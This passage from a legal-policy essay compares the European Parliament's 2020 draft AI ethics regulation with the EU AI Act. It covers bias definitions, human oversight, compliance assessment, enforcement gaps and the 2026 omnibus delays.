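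If she does find out, she can complain to the supervisory authority, which must carry out a new compliance assessment to support her right to redress. This is awkward for the authority, because upholding her complaint might mean admitting that it should not have certified the tool. Even if it upholds the complaint, the draft gives it no express power to award her compensation or make the chain reconsider her application.

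She would have to go to court for that. The chain would presumably produce its certificate, and the draft does not specify how much weight a judge should give it. EU equality law would help her more than Article 13, because once she establishes facts that suggest discrimination, the employer must prove there was none.

### Could anyone comply?

The requirement that data be "unbiased" is hard to apply under the draft's definition. Article 4 defines bias as a "prejudiced personal or social perception" of people, but data cannot perceive people. Draft recital 23 is much broader and treats software as biased where, for example, prejudice leads it to produce "suboptimal results" for any person or group. Almost every system does worse for some group, and it is hard to show whether prejudice is the reason.

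Different measures of equal treatment can also conflict mathematically. Suppose that 80 of 100 loan applicants in one group would repay, and 50 of 100 in another. In both groups, a scoring tool approves 90% of those who would repay and 20% of those who would not. In the first group it approves 76 people, of whom 72 repay (about 95%). In the second it approves 55, of whom 45 repay (about 82%). The tool's error rates are the same for both groups, but its approvals are less reliable for the second. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova proved in 2017 that an imperfect tool cannot equalise all of these measures when the groups' underlying rates differ. A developer would need to know which measure counts, and Article 9 does not specify one.

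Lazcoz Moratinos criticised the definition for leaving out statistical bias, which developers sometimes introduce on purpose to correct an unfair result. He suggested defining bias as any statistical deviation or representation that changes the distribution of goods, services, risks and opportunities. His definition describes the technology better, but it would make Article 9 unworkable, because every CV-screening tool changes the distribution of opportunities. It would be better to drop "unbiased" and keep the ban on unjustified discrimination. Defenders of the draft can point to recital 22, which proposes to tackle bias by regulating how people design and deploy systems. On that reading, Article 9 requires a serious effort to find and correct unfair results.

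He also doubted that any list of protected grounds could be long enough, since machine learning can disadvantage groups that no legislator has thought of, such as people who apply for jobs late at night. His objection largely holds because Article 4 counts only treatment that EU law already prohibits as discrimination, although the English wording, "on grounds such as", seems to leave room for other groups.

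Article 8 is similarly absolute in requiring that "all operations are reproducible". Engineers can often rerun a loan decision exactly if they keep the input and the version of the software. This is harder for a self-driving car, because traffic is never the same twice, and for the many language models that choose their words partly at random. Developers could reconstruct what happened from detailed logs, which would be enough for most investigations but would not meet the article's literal requirement.

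### Could the authorities enforce it?

Public authorities would have had to assess every high-risk system themselves. If a country had 1,000 such systems and each assessment took 20 working days, it would need about 90 full-time assessors to finish within a year, not counting work on updates and complaints. The number of systems and the assessment time are guesses, but recruitment software alone could account for a good part of the 1,000. Lazcoz Moratinos warned that the authorities would need enough money, legal powers and capacity for the workload. Paragraph 127 calls for "sufficient funding" from member states but doesn't specify an amount.

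Supporters could reply that regulators already approve medicines before sale, and that a company checking its own product has an obvious reason to be lenient. Draft recital 13 would also have let the authorities take developers' self-assessments into account. These are good reasons for independent checks on the most dangerous systems, but weaker ones for checks on a category that includes every CV-screening tool in Europe. For most high-risk systems outside regulated products, the AI Act later left the assessment to the provider, as the Portuguese government's guide *Certification and Conformity Assessment* explains.

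The draft was also untidy. In the committee's version, many cross-references led to the wrong article, and one led to an "Article 7bis" that did not exist. The Romanian edition of the adopted text, from the European Parliament (2020), corrects most of them but still contains these errors:

- Article 8(1)(g) requires a way to disable a system that breaches points (a) to (g), and so refers to itself.
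- Article 14(3) and (4) cite Article 20 for the Commission's delegated powers, which are in Article 21.
- Article 20(1) cites Article 8(1) for the high-risk criteria, which are in Article 14(1).
- Article 20(1) also cites Article 17(4) for the binding guidelines, which are in Article 15(3).

Article 20 of the Romanian edition mentions what "the agency" should do, apparently a leftover from the European agency that members had abandoned. This would not have mattered much, because the text was a request, and the Commission's lawyers would have rewritten it before it became law.

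More seriously, the draft contains no fines and no express power to take a system off the market. Lazcoz Moratinos considered this its fundamental limitation, and any question about assessments and certificates secondary. He had been suspicious of a regulation on "ethical principles" from the start, partly because technology companies had used ethical declarations to improve their image, and he looked to the enforcement provisions for reassurance. Parliament's own research service also had reason to worry, since Evas had treated the benefits of a common framework as dependent on oversight and enforcement.

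The draft set no penalties itself, but Article 18(7) would have obliged member states to take "all measures necessary" to implement the rules. In a 1989 case about Greek maize, the EU's Court of Justice had held that member states must provide effective, proportionate and dissuasive penalties where an EU law sets none. National parliaments would therefore have had to introduce penalties, but the 27 countries would probably have chosen very different ones. A company could have faced a heavy fine in one country and a token fine in another. An EU law was supposed to prevent such differences. The AI Act sets common maximum fines, which go up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the Portuguese law firm VdA.

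## What the AI Act took up and what it left out

The European Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021. Its *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2021)206* (2021) describes the proposal as a response to explicit requests from Parliament and from the European Council, the summit of national leaders. It mentions that the resolution came with a draft law and refers to von der Leyen's promise to act on such requests.

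The acknowledgement of Parliament's request remained in the text after three years of negotiation. Recital 5 of the proposal, reproduced in the European Commission's *Considerations on COM(2021)206* (2021), and recital 8 of the final law, the European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), both state that Parliament "specifically requested" the protection of ethical principles. A footnote to recital 8 cites the resolution of 20 October 2020.

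These passages prove that the drafters knew the resolution, but not that they took anything from it, because none of them identifies a provision that came from Parliament's draft. Similar provisions in the two texts would be better evidence, but still not proof, since both could be based on a third text.

The Act uses the term "human-centric" but not "human-made". "Human-centric" appears, for instance, in Article 1, which sets out the Act's purpose, and in recital 6, which adds that AI should "serve as a tool for people". The idea probably behind "human-made", that people must answer for the AI they build, is reflected in the Act's concept of a provider. Article 3 defines a provider as any person or body that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. A company whose AI agents design and train its next product would still be the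 provider, and could not avoid responsibility by arguing that it was barely involved.

### The two texts compared

| Subject | Parliament's 2020 draft | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Human oversight | Full oversight "at any time", control "when needed" (Article 7) | Effective oversight while the system is in use (Article 14) |
| High-risk systems | Listed sectors and uses, if an authority finds a significant risk (Article 14) | Listed uses and some regulated products, with exemptions (Article 6, Annexes I and III) |
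| Who assesses compliance | A public authority | Usually the provider |
| Proof of compliance | European certificate of ethical compliance | CE marking |
| Fundamental-rights impact assessment | None by the deployer | Public bodies, private firms providing public services, lenders, life and health insurers (Article 27) |
| Remote biometric identification | Public authorities only, within limits | Live police use in public banned, with exceptions; other uses high-risk |
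| Environment | Authority assesses high-risk systems | Mostly voluntary codes |
| Military use | Covered | Excluded |
| Complaints | To the supervisory authority | To the market surveillance authority (Article 85) |
| Whistle-blowers | 2019 directive applies | 2019 directive applies (Article 87) |
| "Deployer" | Whoever controls and benefits from a system's operation | Whoever uses a system under their authority, except privately |

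The two texts are fairly close on human oversight. Under Article 14 of the Act, a provider must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, those people must be able to understand the system's limits, notice malfunctions, interpret its output, override it, and stop it safely with a stop button or something similar. Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

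Parliament's draft had stronger wording, since it required people to build and use AI in a way that "guarantees" full oversight. The Act lets the measures vary with the risk, the context and the system's autonomy, but it also covers problems that the draft left out. One is automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily, which misled the radiologists in the mammogram experiment. Overseers must be able to remain aware of this bias, and the provider has to plan for it, though awareness may not cure it.

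The Act also requires prior human approval in one case. When a remote biometric system identifies someone, at least two qualified people must separately confirm the match before the deployer acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for police, border and asylum authorities if it would be disproportionate, which could remove the safeguard for some of the people who need it most.

The Act's list of high-risk uses fills several gaps in Parliament's. Annex III covers software for dismissals as well as recruitment, software for pricing life and health insurance, and systems intended to influence how people vote. Unlike Parliament's draft, the Act doesn't require a use to fall within a listed high-risk sector as well, so the draft's problem with election software doesn't arise.

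However, the provider is now the first to judge whether a listed system is high-risk. Under Article 6(3), it can decide that the system is not high-risk because, for example, the system only performs a narrow procedural task such as sorting documents into categories. The provider must document and register that decision, and it cannot use the exemption for a system that profiles people.

The provider also assesses most systems in Annex III itself, declares that they comply and attaches the CE marking, which is also used on products such as toys and toasters. Independent bodies assess some biometric systems and many products, such as medical devices. This arrangement avoids the staffing problem in Parliament's draft but gives buyers less assurance, because the CE marking means only that the seller has declared the CV-screening tool compliant, not that a public authority has examined it, as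 Parliament's certificate would have meant.

That tool would count as high-risk, because Annex III lists software that filters job applications and the profiling rule blocks the exemption. The Canadian developer must examine its training data for likely bias and take appropriate measures against it. But no authority would have to see, before the tool went on sale, that it shortlisted 30% of the men and 20% of the women. The supermarket chain would not need to carry out a fundamental-rights impact assessment, because it is a private retailer.

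The rejected carer would be better off in one way, because Article 26 requires the chain to tell her that it used the tool. She could then complain to an authority and, under Article 86, ask the chain to explain the tool's role in the decision.

The Act also goes well beyond the draft. Article 5 bans some practices outright, including social scoring, building facial recognition databases by indiscriminately scraping images, and inferring employees' emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. In 2020, two digital rights groups, Access Now and EDRi, called Parliament's resolution "cautious and restrained on fundamental rights" in a statement quoted by CAIDP, an American AI policy group. They complained that it failed to propose a legislative framework that would address the biggest threats from AI or give people's rights any substantive protection. The draft did offer some protection,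 such as Article 9's rule against discrimination by high-risk systems, but it set no fines and left penalties to the member states.

A company that breaches a ban faces the Act's highest fines. Selling a high-risk system without proper oversight can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Act also regulates general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, which Parliament's test of specific uses could not easily cover. According to a European Parliament briefing (2024), stricter rules apply to models with "high-impact capabilities" that could pose a systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations.

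### What became of the general principles

Parliament seems to have dropped the three-part phrase soon after the vote. Its January 2021 resolution on military and civilian AI, which passed by 364 votes to 274 with 52 abstentions, called for people to be able to correct or disable AI that behaves unexpectedly. Parliament's press release, *Guidelines for military and non-military use of Artificial Intelligence*, refers simply to "human control". The co-rapporteurs Brando Benifei and Dragoş Tudorache wanted AI to be "human-centric and trustworthy" in their draft report on the AI Act (European Parliament, 2022).

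The idea of principles for all AI lasted longer. On 14 June 2023, Parliament adopted its negotiating position by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions. The amendments, in the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023), added an Article 4a with general principles for every AI system, beginning with human agency and oversight. EUbusiness, reporting on the vote, listed the same six themes: human oversight, safety, privacy, transparency, non-discrimination, and social and environmental well-being.

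Article 4a was already weaker than Article 5 of the 2020 draft, which would have obliged everyone to respect dignity, autonomy and safety, whatever the level of risk. Article 4a only required companies and other operators to make their "best efforts" to follow its principles, and specified that applying them to AI in general would create no new obligations under the Act.

Article 4a was dropped in the negotiations with the Council, which ended in a political agreement in December 2023. It does not appear in Parliament's final position of March 2024, which, according to a footnote in the text (European Parliament, 2024), replaced the June 2023 amendments. The principles are now in recital 27, which calls them "non-binding" and attributes them to the 2019 expert group.

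The recital's explanations of its principles almost certainly came from Parliament's proposed Article 4a, even though the recital credits the expert group. The recital names seven principles but explains only six, leaving out accountability, the only one missing from Article 4a. It also lists "societal" well-being, the expert group's word, but then explains "social" well-being, the word in Article 4a.

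As a result, the Act requires human oversight for high-risk AI under Article 14 and only recommends it for almost all other AI. The recital encourages companies to use the principles in voluntary codes and good practice. This is close to the Commission's original proposal, which set binding requirements mainly for high-risk systems and relied on voluntary codes for the rest. Before making that proposal, the Commission had considered binding requirements for all AI.

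### Did the resolution cause the similarities?

A simpler explanation for most of the overlap is that Parliament and the Commission both drew on the 2019 guidelines and the 2020 White Paper. The White Paper had already listed the main requirements for high-risk AI: good training data, record-keeping, information for users, accuracy and robustness, and human oversight. Articles 10 to 15 of the Act set much the same requirements. The White Paper also suggested a stop button for driverless cars, and the guidelines included one in their checklist for developers.

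Some of the wording is older than the resolution too. According to recital 6 of the Act, AI should have the "ultimate aim of increasing human well-being", which closely resembles paragraph 2 of the resolution. But the Commission had used almost the same words in an April 2019 policy paper, eighteen months before Parliament voted. Many of the principles go back further. *New Regulation of the European Union on Artificial Intelligence*, a scholarly chapter, points to 2010 UK principles for robotics that already covered safety, transparency, fundamental rights and responsibility for damage.

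In 2020, Parliament argued that the EU should move from guidelines to law, but the Commission was already heading that way. The broadest claim for Parliament's influence would be that it helped to bring about this move, which Smuha's *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council* describes as setting the EU apart from regulators elsewhere, who mostly issued guidelines and recommendations.

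A better test of the resolution's influence is whether the Commission's 2021 proposal took up ideas that were distinctive to Parliament's draft. Such ideas include the environmental assessment, the certificate issued by a public authority and the coverage of military systems, and none of them was in the proposal. The Commission may have considered and rejected them, but even then the resolution did little to shape the proposal.

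The evidence is better for Parliament's own amendments in 2023. They replaced "user", the Commission's term for an organisation that uses AI, with "deployer", and added a right to complain for affected people and protection for whistle-blowers, neither of which was in the Commission's proposal. They also specified that stopping a system should leave it in a "safe state", which resembles the return to an earlier safe state in recital 10 of Parliament's 2020 draft. All these ideas had been in that draft in some form, and they are all in the final Act.

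Some of the same people were also involved. Voss, who had rewritten much of the 2020 text, was responsible for the European Parliament's *Opinion of the Committee on Legal Affairs* (2022) on the AI Act. But his role is an imperfect link between the two texts, because he had tried to delete parts of the 2020 one, apparently including "human-made".

Each of these changes also has another possible source. "Deployer" was in both the guidelines and the White Paper, and "safe state" is a standard term in safety engineering. The EU's data protection authorities had complained in June 2021 that the Commission's proposal overlooked the people whom AI affects. Members probably did reuse some of their work from 2020, since they had a complete draft that Parliament had passed by a large majority. But to prove it, we would need working drafts or testimony linking a particular clause to the resolution.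 García del Blanco would be an obvious person to ask, though any rapporteur has a reason to see his own work in the final law.

### What applies in December 2026

Article 14 has not yet taken effect. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026 to the uses listed in Annex III, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law that amends the Act, postponed it. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), the new law took effect on 27 July, six days before the original date.

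| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | First bans; duty to promote AI literacy among staff |
| 2 August 2025 | Rules for general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency rules, such as telling people that they are talking to a chatbot |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans on AI that makes sexual images of people without consent or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for Annex III uses, including recruitment |
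| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in regulated products |

The omnibus did not change the wording of Articles 14 and 26, but its delay of the high-risk rules still affects human oversight, especially for systems already on the market. The Act exempts high-risk systems sold before the rules apply unless their design later changes significantly, so the delay also extends the period in which systems can qualify for this exemption. If the Canadian company starts selling its CV-screening tool in the EU before 2 December 2027 and never significantly changes its design, the high-risk duties will not apply to that tool. Systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design does not change.

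Defenders of such an exemption usually argue that companies should not have to redesign products that were lawful when they sold them. That makes sense for a lift or an X-ray machine with a long working life, but less so for software, which developers can update cheaply. The exemption could also discourage improvements. A developer that found its tool was unfair to women might hesitate to redesign it if a significant change would trigger every other duty in the Act.

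For AI in regulated products, the Commission must specify by August 2027 where companies can follow existing product law instead of certain requirements of the Act, including Article 14. It may do this only where the product law protects people at least as well. Machinery, such as factory robots, moves almost entirely out of the Act, and the Commission must write matching requirements into machinery law by August 2028. These changes could spare manufacturers from proving the same thing twice. But a safety rule about emergency stops would not be equivalent to Article 14 if it ignored automation bias.

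The omnibus also softened the duty to train staff. Companies originally had to do their best to ensure a "sufficient level" of AI literacy. Now they must take measures to support it, but they don't have to guarantee any specific level. The people assigned to oversee high-risk systems will still need the competence and training that Article 26 requires, and the Commission must now issue guidelines on that article.

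Late technical standards were one of the main reasons for the delay (recitals 2 and 40 of the omnibus). The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have been drafting one, prEN 18229-1, on logging, transparency and human oversight. Such standards are voluntary, but once the Commission publishes a reference to one in the EU's Official Journal, authorities must presume that a system following it meets the requirements that the standard covers. Without such a standard, a provider can still comply with Article 14 but has to work out for itself what effective oversight requires.
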